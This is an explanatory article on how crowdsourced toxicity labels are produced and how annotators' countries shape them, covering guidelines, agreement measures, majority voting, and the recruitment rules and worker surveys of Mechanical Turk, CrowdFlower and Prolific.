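# Crowdsourced toxicity labels and the countries they represent: Mechanical Turk, Prolific and the limits of their workforces

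## How posts become labelled toxicity data

Toxicity detection is the automatic recognition of rude, abusive or hateful text. Newspapers and social media companies use it to find comments that need a moderator's attention, and developers of language models use it to clean training text and score their models' output. The software learns from examples, usually thousands of posts that people have marked as toxic or not. Researchers often hire these people, called annotators, through crowdsourcing platforms, which are websites that split a job into small paid tasks and offer them to workers online. Two well-known platforms are Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on 30 September 2026.

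Both platforms draw their workers from a limited set of countries, and most of the posts come from sites whose users are concentrated in a few countries. Software trained on the labels may therefore reflect the judgement of people in some countries but be used in many more. How much this matters depends on how differently people in different countries would label the same post, and on how researchers handle that disagreement before they train a model on the labels.

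Labels of this kind can end up in widely used tools. Perspective API, a free toxicity scorer that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 research papers that use or study the tool; 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 to evaluate them. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so nobody outside the company can trace the tool's known biases back to them.

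### One post, from website to label

Suppose a cricket fan writes, "Paki bowlers on fire today, what a spell." Posts like this usually go through the same process to become labelled data. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) divides that process into seven decisions, starting with how to define hate and ending with how to combine the annotators' votes.

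Toxic posts are a small share of what people write, so a random sample would contain few of them. Researchers commonly search a site for keywords instead, such as slurs. Annotators then usually see only the text of a post, without the thread it answered or any hint of where its author lives.

Researchers next choose a set of labels, which may be yes or no, several categories, or a scale from 1 to 5, and write guidelines for annotators. In 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues proposed sorting guidelines into two types. Prescriptive guidelines set one standard and treat departures from it as mistakes. Descriptive guidelines ask for the annotator's own opinion and treat differences as information. Bhandari classes 18 of 22 English datasets as at least moderately prescriptive. An annotator's background, including their country, would have more influence on their answer to "do you find this hateful?"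 than on a label set by a rule that "Paki" always counts as toxic.

The platform then offers the task to workers who meet the researchers' conditions, and several of them, often three, label the post independently. To catch careless work, researchers can include control posts with predetermined answers and drop workers who get too many wrong. This is a sensible guard against random clicking, but if the researchers based those answers on one country's norms, an attentive worker from another country can fail.

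Researchers then combine each post's labels into one. In 12 of Bhandari's 22 datasets they took the majority label, the answer that most annotators gave, and in three they took an average. Perspective's developers kept the share of votes, so a post that three of ten annotators found toxic entered training with a score of 0.3. Finally, the researchers release the posts with their labels. If they publish only the majority label, a post on which the annotators split two to one looks the same as a post on which all three agreed.

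### Toxic, offensive and hateful

Guidelines have to specify what annotators are looking for, and the notions in use overlap. Toxic language is the broadest, covering rude, abusive, offensive or hateful text. Perspective API's *How it Works* uses a narrower and more unusual definition, a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion.

Offensive language depends more on wording than hate speech does. The definition from the 2019 Offensive Language Identification Dataset, reprinted in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), covers insults, threats and any profanity, targeted or not. Hate speech depends on the target, because it attacks or demeans people for a group identity such as ethnicity, religion or gender. The definition in *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of datasets in African languages, also includes encouraging violence against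 such a group.

The same sentence can meet one of these definitions and not another. "What a damn good match" is offensive by the 2019 definition because it contains a swear word, but it is not hate speech and would probably not make anyone leave a discussion. A courteous argument that followers of some religion should lose the vote is hate speech even though it contains no swear word. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) describes how researchers often conflate hate speech, harassment, profanity and incivility, which makes datasets hard to compare.

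All three definitions also require the annotator to consider something outside the text. Under Jigsaw's, annotators have to predict how other people will behave, and their prediction depends on which people they have in mind. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic content from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there, so content that drives some readers away evidently keeps others reading. (They also found that Jigsaw's public definition required a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while its instructions to annotators required only one of the two.) Annotators need a sense of which words are rude to judge offensiveness, and they need to know how a word affects the people it names to judge hate. Under one of the dataset definitions reprinted in *SMARTER* (2025), they are to go by a word's context and not its mere presence.

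"Paki" is a hard case for that instruction because its meaning changes with the country. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses it as an example, since it is a neutral abbreviation of "Pakistani" in Pakistan but a racial slur in the United Kingdom. The guide to Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021), which the polling firm Ipsos MORI prepared for the UK broadcasting regulator, puts the word in its strongest category. It is still used as a slur. In *OfCom should state clearly that X is not upholding legal duties*, Katwala and Mohammad (2026) describe reporting posts to X as hate crimes because they contained the word, and say the platform sided with the perpetrator more than 95% of the time.

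So two annotators can both follow the guidelines correctly and still read the same post differently. An annotator in Lahore may see a compliment to some bowlers, while one in Leeds sees a compliment that contains a slur.

### How much annotators agree

Annotators often disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-examines the individual votes in HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In the training portion, the annotators were not unanimous on 48.7% of posts. Bhandari counts HateXplain among the highly prescriptive datasets, so they disagreed this often despite detailed rules. In 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test portion, every annotator saw some harm and they disagreed only about whether it amounted to hate.

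Researchers summarise such patterns with measures of inter-annotator agreement. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of posts on which two annotators give the same label. Here are two invented annotators and ten invented posts, with T for toxic and N for not toxic:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | T | T | N | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |
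| Annotator B | T | N | T | N | N | N | N | N | N | N |

The two annotators agree on eight posts out of ten, so raw agreement is 80%. This figure is high partly because both label most posts "not toxic" and would often match even without reading them. Of the posts that at least one of them labelled toxic, they agree on one in three.

Krippendorff's alpha, after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this. It compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce from the same labels:

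α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is 2 posts in 10, or 0.2. Expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty will differ. Four labels are "toxic" and sixteen are "not toxic", so this probability is 2 × (4/20) × (16/19), or about 0.337. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.337, which is 0.41. If the annotators had agreed that four posts were toxic and four were harmless, and split on the other two, raw agreement would still be 80%, but alpha would be 0.62, because chance agreement is less likely when the two labels are equally common.

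An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A value near 0.4 means that annotators disagreed about 60% as often as they would have if someone had shuffled their labels among the posts, not that they agreed on 40% of posts. Krippendorff recommended 0.8 as the standard for reliable data and 0.667 as the lowest value for tentative conclusions, so at 0.4 one annotator's label is a poor guide to what another would have chosen.

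Alpha alone doesn't show a researcher why annotators disagree, though. If A and B in the table were each joined by a compatriot who copied their labels exactly, annotators from the same country would agree perfectly, yet alpha across all four would be only 0.59. A single group of moderately careless people could produce the same score.

HateXplain offers some evidence that carelessness does not explain disagreements between annotators, because its annotators also marked the words behind their labels. Where two annotators split between "hate speech" and "offensive", their marked words overlapped by more than half in 58.2% of pairs, and some pairs marked exactly the same words. They seem to have read the posts the same way but applied different thresholds for hate speech. But with three annotators per post and no record of their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues could not tell whether the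 thresholds varied with culture or with personal taste.

### How the mix of countries flips a label

Suppose five annotators label the cricket post, and everyone in Britain considers it toxic while everyone in Pakistan does not. By majority vote, three Britons and two Pakistanis produce the label "toxic", while two Britons and three Pakistanis produce "not toxic", even though the post and people's opinions of it are the same in both cases.

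Annotators within a real country differ more than the last column of the table implies. That column treats every annotator in Britain as having an 80% chance of marking the post toxic, and every annotator in Pakistan as having a 20% chance.

| In Britain | In Pakistan | Majority label if countries vote as blocs | Chance of "toxic" at 80% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | toxic | 94% |
| 4 | 1 | toxic | 85% |
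| 3 | 2 | toxic | 65% |
| 2 | 3 | not toxic | 35% |
| 1 | 4 | not toxic | 15% |
| 0 | 5 | not toxic | 6% |

Swapping one annotator in the middle of the table moves the chance by 30 points. This is possible because the panels are small. For the 2026 update of Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021), at least 1,000 British adults assessed each word, so no single respondent could have much effect on the result. But the mix of countries matters only for posts that people in different countries judge differently. A death threat would presumably get the same label from any five people in the table.

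A model trained on majority labels doesn't learn how much the annotators disagreed. In the HateXplain study, such a model matched the majority label on about 80% of the unanimous test posts and about 58% of the disputed ones. When it confused hate with offence, its average confidence was still 0.71. Only parallel annotation can show whether countries disagree over many posts, as in CREHate, for which annotators in five countries labelled the same English posts.

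### Where countries enter, and what a country stands for

The platform decides who can join, so the five annotators are not a random sample of the world's population. A country from which the platform accepts no workers is a coverage gap, because its people are missing from the worker pool however the researchers write the task. Bhandari warns that Mechanical Turk's geographical restrictions can make it hard to hire annotators from a particular region or culture. The researchers then screen the workers who did join, using filters such as country of residence or past approval rate. They also decide whose posts they collect when they choose a site, a language and a list of keywords.

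Posts and their annotators may come from different places, because joining rules and filters determine who annotates but not where the posts are collected. A panel in Britain may well label a post from Karachi, and readers can rarely tell this from the published data. Tonneau and colleagues found no English hate speech dataset that reported both origins.

Researchers use country as a proxy for culture, meaning the shared norms and history that make a word hurtful in one place but not in another. They use language more often. Among the papers surveyed in *CultureMINE* (2026), 72.8% used language as their main proxy for culture and 22.2% used a country or region. Language alone is too coarse for English posts, because it groups posts from Lahore with posts from Leeds, so Tonneau and colleagues combine language with country.

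Convenience is also a major reason for using country as a proxy for culture, since platforms record where workers live and researchers can filter on it. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) calls its use of country a pragmatic choice, given the datasets available, and concedes that it obscures the diversity within each country. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) defends such proxies as useful in practice when the aim is to show that non-Western practices are poorly represented. That seems fair, because a coarse measure can show that a gap exists even if it cannot show whose norms are missing.

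*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025) objects that national groupings hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences and overlook diasporas. A Dalit and a Brahmin in India share a country label, though a caste slur targets only one of them. A Christian and a Muslim in Pakistan also share a label. Within the United States, Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that Black annotators were more likely than white annotators to rate anti-Black posts as offensive. A filter that admits only American workers does not balance the two groups.

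Even within Britain, people differ on how offensive "Paki" is. In Ofcom's discussion groups, first-generation South Asian participants were more likely to find the word strongly offensive, and described being abused with it. Second-generation participants still rated it as strong, but more of them had used it among friends in a reclaimed sense. The second generation took more offence than the first at "curry muncher". A dataset that records only "United Kingdom" would not distinguish these groups from each other or from the rest of the country.

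Researchers also run the opposite risk of treating the views of a few individuals as those of a culture. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) reviewed the limitations that researchers acknowledged in 57 papers on culture, 36% of which used nationality as a proxy for it. A recurring worry was that annotators' personal preferences had been mistaken for cultural ones.

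## How Mechanical Turk and Prolific recruit and filter workers

People can label posts for toxicity only if a platform accepts them as workers, shows them the task and pays them. Mechanical Turk took applications from most of the world but paid many people in gift cards. Prolific accepts only people who live in 36 countries and pays them all in cash.

### Joining Mechanical Turk and getting paid

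According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, applicants gave a name, an email address and a country of residence, and Amazon replied within three business days. Before their first task, they also had to complete a tax interview, which asked for a permanent address, and pass an automated identity check that they could not appeal. Americans living abroad could not work on the platform, so an American in Lagos could not have served as an annotator for either the United States or Nigeria.

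Amazon said Mechanical Turk had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) notes that this figure came from product documentation, not a recent count. Surveys of active workers show a much narrower geographic spread.

Payment rules probably narrowed the workforce more than registration did. Amazon paid only in US dollars or Amazon.com gift cards. Workers in the United States could have the money sent to their bank, while workers elsewhere received gift cards unless Amazon also let them use a US bank account. Turkopticon, a worker-run advocacy group, advised workers in 24 countries, all European except Australia and Canada, to open such an account through the money-transfer company Wise.

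For many others, the gift card was the only option. For *The Impact of Gift Card Payments on MTurk Workers*, Chávez (2024) interviewed seven people from Pakistan, Colombia, the Philippines, Venezuela, Brazil, India and Kenya whom Amazon was paying or had paid this way. To buy food or pay rent, they had to find someone to exchange the credit for money, and they lost a significant part of their wages doing so. Seven interviews can't show how many people gave up or never joined, but the same task clearly paid these workers less than it paid workers in the United States. India was an exception for a time. According to the *Registration / Start Guide*, an older wiki that workers wrote for each other, Indians were the only workers outside the United States who could receive money in a local bank account. That may help explain why India had so many more workers than other countries outside the US.

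### Task lists and filters

Workers on Mechanical Turk chose from an open list of tasks, and whoever accepted a task first got it. The researcher, or "requester" in Amazon's terms, could use filters to limit who was eligible, most commonly by a worker's record and location.

The approval rate was the percentage of a worker's submissions that requesters had accepted. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Managing qualification types* gives a rate of at least 95% as an example of a filter. Its technical guide *QualificationRequirement* explains that the system showed a rate of 100% for anyone with fewer than 100 submissions, because a single rejection would otherwise change the rate too much. So a worker with 50 rejections out of 90 submissions would have passed even a 99% filter.

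Researchers also required a minimum number of approved tasks, which excluded workers whose high approval rates were based on only a few tasks. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024), a study of YouTube search results in the United States and South Africa, required 1,000 approved tasks, a 99% approval rate and a perfect score on a qualification test. A worker with exactly 1,000 approvals could have had at most about ten rejections.

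Such filters select for experience and care, but like control posts, they may also select for workers who agree with the requester. Requesters could reject answers they believed were wrong, so a worker from a country with different norms could have honest toxicity labels rejected and then lose access to other researchers' tasks as well.

Amazon also asked requesters to put "adult content" in the title of tasks with offensive material and to admit only workers who had confirmed that they were over 18 and willing to see it. This protected workers from seeing such material unexpectedly, but it also meant that the annotators of a toxicity dataset could all be people who had agreed in advance to read offensive posts. They may be harder to offend than other people in their country.

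### False locations

The location filter could admit or exclude up to 30 countries at once, and it could filter by state within the United States. But it relied on the address workers gave when they created their accounts. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required workers to keep their details accurate and limited each person to one account, but Amazon disclaimed responsibility for screening anyone. The tax interview and identity check made lying harder, but they could not show who was using an account a year later, or from where.

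Workers also had reasons to lie about their location. By default, they could see tasks that the filter stopped them from accepting, so a worker in Caracas could look through tasks open only to Americans. A US account also came with bank payments instead of gift cards. In 2020, Ryan Kennedy and colleagues examined 38 studies for workers who had used remote servers to hide their location. They found that the practice had increased but was not new, and that these workers gave especially poor answers.

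Toxicity labels described as "annotated by US workers" may therefore include some from people living elsewhere, even if the researchers requested only US workers. The errors are probably mostly workers abroad claiming to live in the US, since few people in the US had anything to gain by claiming to live elsewhere. These errors would make US labels look more like another country's than they are, because some of the supposed Americans would be judging by that country's norms.

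### The closure of Mechanical Turk

At the beginning of July 2026, Amazon announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from 30 July, but promised that existing users would not be affected. Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*, took this as a sign that Amazon would soon retire the service. On 25 August, news broke that Amazon would close it. Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on the platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that only a fraction of users saw the banner with the announcement and that most workers heard the news from each other. Amazon sent a bulk email on 27 August and closed the platform permanently on 30 September.

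Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) add that two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, lost access to the workforce on the same day. Requesters can look up their old transactions until 28 January 2027.

Nobody can now repeat a Mechanical Turk study with the workers who were on the platform. Researchers who rerun an old labelling task on Prolific change the mix of countries, the filters, the pay and the year at once, so they can't tell which change caused any difference in the labels. They can still reanalyse published votes, as Muhumuza and colleagues did with HateXplain, whose annotators came from Mechanical Turk. But if the original team never recorded where the annotators lived, researchers can no longer ask them through the platform.

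### CrowdFlower and its channels

CrowdFlower, which launched in 2007, was another major source of early toxicity labels. In 2017, for example, Thomas Davidson and colleagues published a hate speech dataset of about 25,000 tweets that CrowdFlower workers had labelled. The company renamed itself Figure Eight in 2018, and the Australian data company Appen bought it in 2019. Bhandari names Appen and Mechanical Turk as popular choices for hiring hate speech annotators.

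CrowdFlower relied heavily on members of outside websites, which it called channels, to do its labelling. Many channels were reward sites such as ClixSense and NeoBux, where people also earned small sums by viewing adverts or answering surveys. Mechanical Turk was also a channel for some years. Depending on the channel, workers received money, points or credit for online games.

The mix of countries in a CrowdFlower dataset therefore depended partly on where these websites were popular at the time. Researchers could restrict a task to certain countries. CrowdFlower inferred a worker's country from their internet address instead of asking for it, so a worker could get around the restriction with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else. The downloaded results listed a country and a channel for every label, so researchers could at least check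 whom they had reached.

### Who can join Prolific

In April 2026, Prolific listed 36 supported countries. Of these, 34 belong to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the other two are Brazil and Croatia. The list left out India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and every Arab country. There is no sign of a major expansion since then, as Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* still gave non-OECD countries as its example of unsupported places in November 2026.

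Prolific explains in its *Participant FAQs* that it cannot confidently verify identity documents from some countries. Payment is also a constraint, because a country must be supported by PayPal and Hyperwallet, the two payment services Prolific mentions in *I'm moving countries; can I keep my account?*.

People in a supported country first join a waitlist. Prolific invites them based on which demographic groups and skills researchers request, not in order of sign-up, so some wait hours and others wait months. The worker pool therefore partly reflects past demand. If few researchers request Chileans, Prolific has little reason to invite more, and the next researcher who wants Chileans will find few.

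Invited people then have to prove where they live. Prolific's *Verification and Onboarding Guide* asks for photo ID from their country of residence, a mobile number registered there and a PayPal account in the same country. EU citizens living elsewhere in the EU may use documents from their home country, as may Irish citizens in the UK. Prolific can put an account on hold if its owner takes part from another country or uses a VPN. These checks make it harder to fake a location than it was on Mechanical Turk, but they also turn away some honest people. For example, a Pakistani student who has just arrived in Leeds with only a Pakistani passport would have to get British photo ID first.

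Prolific also required a minimum rate of pay of £6 or $8 an hour in 2025, whereas Mechanical Turk had no hourly minimum. Prolific's minimum is unlikely to make annotation unaffordable. At 15 seconds a label, collecting three labels for each of 20,000 posts takes 250 hours of work, which would cost £1,500 at the minimum rate before fees.

### South Africa's disappearance from the list

South Africa used to be Prolific's main source of workers outside rich countries. When researchers recruited people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, in late 2023, all 6,584 eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa. In 2024, Prolific's *What's New* still advertised South Africa as one of the countries with more than 1,000 participants. South Africans were also overrepresented in the sample of *SCOOTER* (2025), a study of manipulated images. By April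 2026 the country was no longer on Prolific's list, which gives no date or reason for the removal.

It is unclear whether South Africans who already had accounts can still use them. Prolific's rules on moving shut out members who move to an unsupported country, but don't cover members who stay in a country that loses support. Nine of the 109 participants in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) were South African. Their pay followed the UK Living Wage for 2025, so some South Africans were still taking part around then, though they could have been living abroad.

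A researcher can check whether Prolific still has members in South Africa by setting the residence filter to that country. Prolific then estimates how many matching members have been active in the past 90 days, as *Measuring Relationship Influences on Romantic Couples’ Cancer-Related Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* explains. Without new sign-ups, any remaining group can only shrink. South Africa and Singapore were two of the five countries whose annotators labelled posts for CREHate, so a team repeating that experiment could not count on Prolific to supply annotators from either country.

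The old South African pool did not represent the country's population either. *Understanding HIV Vaccine Misinformation and Vaccine Intentions Among Young Women*, a survey of South African residents on Prolific, warns that participants there were more educated than the general population.

### Why a nationality filter finds emigrants

Prolific's *High-quality data, your own tools, faster insights* advertises more than 300 filters. Three of them cover country of residence, country of birth and nationality. These can select different people because someone from an unsupported country can join if they live in a supported one. For example, a search for residents of India should find nobody, but a search for Indian nationals finds those living in supported countries such as Britain, Canada and the United States.

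*Activating the Annotator* (2026) used 104 annotators from Prolific. They were born in 23 countries, but all of them lived in Canada or the United States, and 49 had migrated there. This may be just what the researchers need to study people's lived experience. But if they reported the labels by country of birth, readers could mistake them for the views of people living in 23 countries.

Emigrants often have more education or money than the people who stayed behind, and they have learned what counts as an insult in their new country. This could matter a great deal for the cricket post, since first-generation South Asians in Ofcom's discussion groups tended to find "Paki" strongly offensive. A researcher who filtered for Pakistani nationals in Britain might therefore get more "toxic" labels than from the British public, and conclude the opposite of what a panel in Lahore would have shown.

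Some researchers instead ask workers where they grew up. In *Reading between the Lines* (2025), a study of gaps in cross-cultural communication, Prolific participants reported where they had spent most of their time before the age of 18. This is a better guide than nationality to the norms someone grew up with, but it does not account for later experience. Indians were still hard to recruit. Of the 50 participants, 22 were from Mexico, 20 from the United States and 8 from India.

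Papers don't always make clear whether they filtered workers by residence or nationality. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, wanted people from the Global South to judge scientific abstracts, and recruited 400 on Prolific from a list of 29 permitted countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa. Ninety per cent of the participants were from Africa. If the list referred to residence, most of them probably lived in South Africa, given the PRISM researchers' findings in 2023. If it referred to nationality, the sample could include Nigerians living in London.

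### Representative samples

Filtering by residence alone does not produce a typical group of residents, so Prolific also offers representative samples, which match a country's population on a few characteristics. In November 2026, it still offered them only for the United Kingdom and the United States, the same two countries for which PRISM had used them three years earlier.

For its standard representative sample, Prolific divides people into 50 groups by five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic categories, and fills each group in proportion to census figures. The minimum sample size is 300 people. Prolific puts at least one person in every group, so in a small sample one participant may represent a whole group. The method doesn't balance education or income, and it can only draw on people who use Prolific.

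Its ethnic categories (White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other) are also broad for work on slurs. A British sample could have the right share of Asian participants but hardly any Pakistanis.

For all other countries, researchers have to balance the sample themselves. The PRISM researchers found that 46% of their eligible workers in Europe were Portuguese, German or Polish, so a single open study would have filled largely with these three groups. They instead ran a separate study in each country and capped each at 100 places, except for the two representative samples.

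### A researcher who needs three countries

Suppose a researcher wants 100 annotators from each of the United States, India and Nigeria to label the same English posts. The table shows how much of this sample she could recruit through each route.

| Route | United States | India | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, location filter, until September 2026 | Available, with some false locations | Available, though many workers received gift cards | Available, but probably with gift cards as the only pay |
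| Mechanical Turk now | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Prolific, residence filter | Available | Unsupported country | Unsupported country |
| Prolific, nationality filter | Americans at home and abroad | Indians abroad only | Nigerians abroad only |
| Prolific, representative sample | Minimum of 300 people | Not offered | Not offered |

She can easily recruit the American group on Prolific with a residence filter, but she would have to triple its size to make it representative. She should also recruit more than 100 people, because some will fail her quality checks. Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of their 400 participants, mostly for failing two trick questions that specified which button to click. At that rate, she would need about 190 recruits to keep 100.

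Prolific's list of supported countries excludes everyone who lives in India. A researcher can filter by nationality instead, which selects Indian emigrants, or by country of birth, which selects a somewhat different group of emigrants. India does not allow dual citizenship, so someone born in India who has become a British citizen is excluded by the nationality filter but included by the country-of-birth filter.

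The same list excludes residents of Nigeria. Until September she could have set Mechanical Turk's location filter to Nigeria, but poor pay options had given people there little reason to sign up, so she might have waited a long time for 100 workers. Bhandari suggests open-source annotation software when a platform's geographical limits get in the way. Such software displays posts and stores labels, but it does not supply annotators. *Reading between the Lines* used one such program, Label Studio, and still had to recruit its participants on Prolific.

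She could settle for Indians and Nigerians living abroad, provided she publishes their country of residence alongside their nationality. Prolific supplies both, along with country of birth. *SCOOTER* merged the three into one because they hardly differed in its sample, which was not selected by nationality. In her sample, nationality and residence would differ for every Indian and Nigerian annotator. If she merged them under "India" and "Nigeria", users of the dataset would wrongly think she had recruited people living in those countries.

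## What worker surveys and dataset records show about annotators

A platform's rules on who can join don't show who actually works there. In Amazon's figure of 190 countries, a country with one worker would count the same as one with 50,000. Amazon did not publish a breakdown of its workforce, so researchers posted short paid surveys on Mechanical Turk asking workers about themselves.

### Mechanical Turk from 2010 to 2017

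Ipeirotis, in *Demographics of Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 1,000 workers over three weeks in February 2010. They came from 66 countries, but 46.8% lived in the United States and 34.0% in India, which left 19.2% for the other 64. (The paper's abstract rounds these shares to 50% and 40%, which overstates India's in particular.)

India's large share was new. Americans had typically made up 70% to 80% of participants in earlier surveys, but their share fell below half after Amazon began paying workers in India in rupees. Ipeirotis attributes the shift to the rupee payments, which supports the view that payment rules affected which countries workers came from more than registration rules did.

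Five years later, most workers were again in the United States. For *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018) posted a five-cent survey every 15 minutes from March 2015 to July 2017 and let each worker answer once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. About 75% lived in the United States, 16% in India, 1.1% in Canada and 0.7% in Great Britain. No other country reached half a per cent. Amazon had restricted foreign sign-ups in 2012, which may explain part of India's decline. The shares of Canadians, Britons and some other nationalities jumped around May 2016, when the researchers believe Amazon lifted the restriction, but soon began to fall back.

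The American workers tended to be younger and poorer than Americans in general. In the later survey, 60% of all workers were born after 1980, compared with 40% of working-age Americans. The median household income was about $47,000 for American workers and $57,000 for the country, and the workers' households were half as likely to earn over $100,000. In 2010, workers in both the United States and India reported more education than their general populations, which Ipeirotis attributes partly to their youth. More than 55% of the Indian workers had household incomes below $10,000 a year.

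An "American" majority label from Mechanical Turk is therefore better described as the view of young, educated Americans with modest incomes. Indian workers may have been even less typical of their country, because these tasks require reading English well.

### Estimating the size of the pool

Difallah and colleagues also estimated how many workers there were in total, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals. An ecologist catches some fish, marks them and releases them. If a fifth of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population. In symbols, the estimate is

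N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of individuals in both. In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered the survey, and in June 2,828 did. Of these, 593 answered in both months, so the formula gives 2,812 × 2,828 ÷ 593, or about 13,410 workers.

This estimate is far too low because the formula assumes that everyone is equally easy to catch. Here is an invented pool of 1,000 workers, in which 100 eager workers each have a 90% chance of answering in a given month and 900 reluctant workers have a 10% chance:

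| | In the pool | Answer in April | Answer in June | Answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 |
| Reluctant | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 90 |

The formula gives 180 × 180 ÷ 90, or 360 workers, about a third of the true number. The estimate is too low because the eager workers turn up both times, which makes the two samples overlap heavily. Departures push the estimate up, because a marked worker who has left can't appear in the second sample. On Mechanical Turk, about half of the workers left within 404 days.

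In Difallah and colleagues' data, far more people answered only once, and far more answered month after month, than would have if all workers had been equally likely to answer. The researchers therefore let the chance of answering vary between workers and fitted a curve to the number of times each person had appeared. Based on this curve, they estimated that 78% of workers never answered during the 28 months. The 39,461 people observed would then be the other 22% of a total of about 178,800. A more cautious method gave a minimum of 97,579. Only about 2,450 workers would have been available at any one time.

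*The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 amazon mechanical turk workers* (2015) gave a much smaller estimate, using the same family of methods on 33,408 participants from seven laboratories. Difallah and colleagues reject its figure as a product of the equal-chances assumption. The figure is surely too low as a count of all workers. But a team that posts a labelling task for a few days will mostly get the eager workers, so 7,300 may be closer to the number of people it could realistically reach.

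Workers' eagerness to answer surveys can also distort country shares. Suppose that 50 of the eager workers and 90 of the reluctant ones in the invented pool live in India. They make up 14% of the pool but give 54 of the 180 answers in April, or 30%. The real distortion was smaller. The odds that an Indian worker would answer were 1.46 times those of other workers, so the researchers lowered their estimate of India's share from 16% to between 10% and 14%. They could make this correction only because they had followed the same people for more than two years. A one-off survey, such as the one from 2010, can't show whether a country's share is large because it has many workers or because its workers are more willing to answer.

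### CrowdFlower's different workforce

Surveys of Mechanical Turk workers are a poor guide to who labelled datasets on CrowdFlower, which attracted people from many more countries. *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2015 survey in which only 2.8% of CrowdFlower workers were in the United States and 8.5% in India. The CrowdFlower workers had more education than the Americans on Mechanical Turk but less than the Indians there.

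For their own survey, Posch and colleagues requested 900 responses from each of ten countries in late 2016 and another 900 from each in mid-2017. After removing everyone who failed any of four attention checks, they had 11,946 responses. Because they set equal quotas, their data can't show each country's share of the platform. They chose Venezuela because it was the most active country on CrowdFlower at the time, with 18.5% of the site's traffic.

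The quotas allow comparisons between countries. Most workers in every country were between 18 and 34. Russia had the oldest workforce, and Venezuela had the largest share of 18- to 24-year-olds. Men made up more than 60% of workers in most countries, but women were the majority in the United States and the Philippines. In nine of the countries, over 35% of workers had a full-time job besides CrowdFlower. In Venezuela, 28% did in the first round and 23% in the second.

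### Prolific's shifting membership

Published samples from Prolific are harder to interpret, because researchers usually choose the country themselves. *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023), by staff of Prolific and the experiment-hosting company Gorilla, covers 152,127 studies run on Prolific in 2022. Researchers filtered by country of residence in 74% of them, compared with 25% for age and 6% for sex. An all-British sample therefore normally reflects the researcher's request rather than Prolific's membership. British members were the most active in the same analysis, followed by Americans.

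Studies without a country filter reveal more about where Prolific's members live. *SCOOTER* required only fluent English and normal colour vision, and 346 people completed its image-rating task. South Africans were overrepresented in the sample, while people from Asia, the Americas and Oceania were underrepresented. The median age was 29, compared with 40 across the OECD. The language requirement probably favoured South Africa over countries such as Poland, so the sample does not give the country shares of the whole membership. It is also out of date, because Prolific no longer lists South Africa.

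Participants recruited by native language may not live where that language is mainly spoken. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots correct false statements, recruited 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese on Prolific. It required the English speakers to live in the United States but set no location for the other two groups. Since China is not among Prolific's supported countries, the Chinese speakers presumably lived elsewhere. They reported more education than the German speakers, who reported more than the English speakers. The researchers tried to balance education across the groups, but Prolific had too few Chinese participants to do so at scale. Toxicity labels from a group like these Chinese speakers would call for the same caution as labels from emigrants recruited with a nationality filter.

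A platform's membership can also change within days. On 23 July 2021, Sarah Frank, a teenager from Florida, recommended Prolific in a TikTok video as a way to earn extra money. The video had 4.1 million views, mostly from young women, according to Boing Boing's *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies* (2021), which draws on reporting by The Verge. In Prolific's own account, *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Charalambides (2021) writes that the platform gained around 30,000 members, who were disproportionately women in their twenties.

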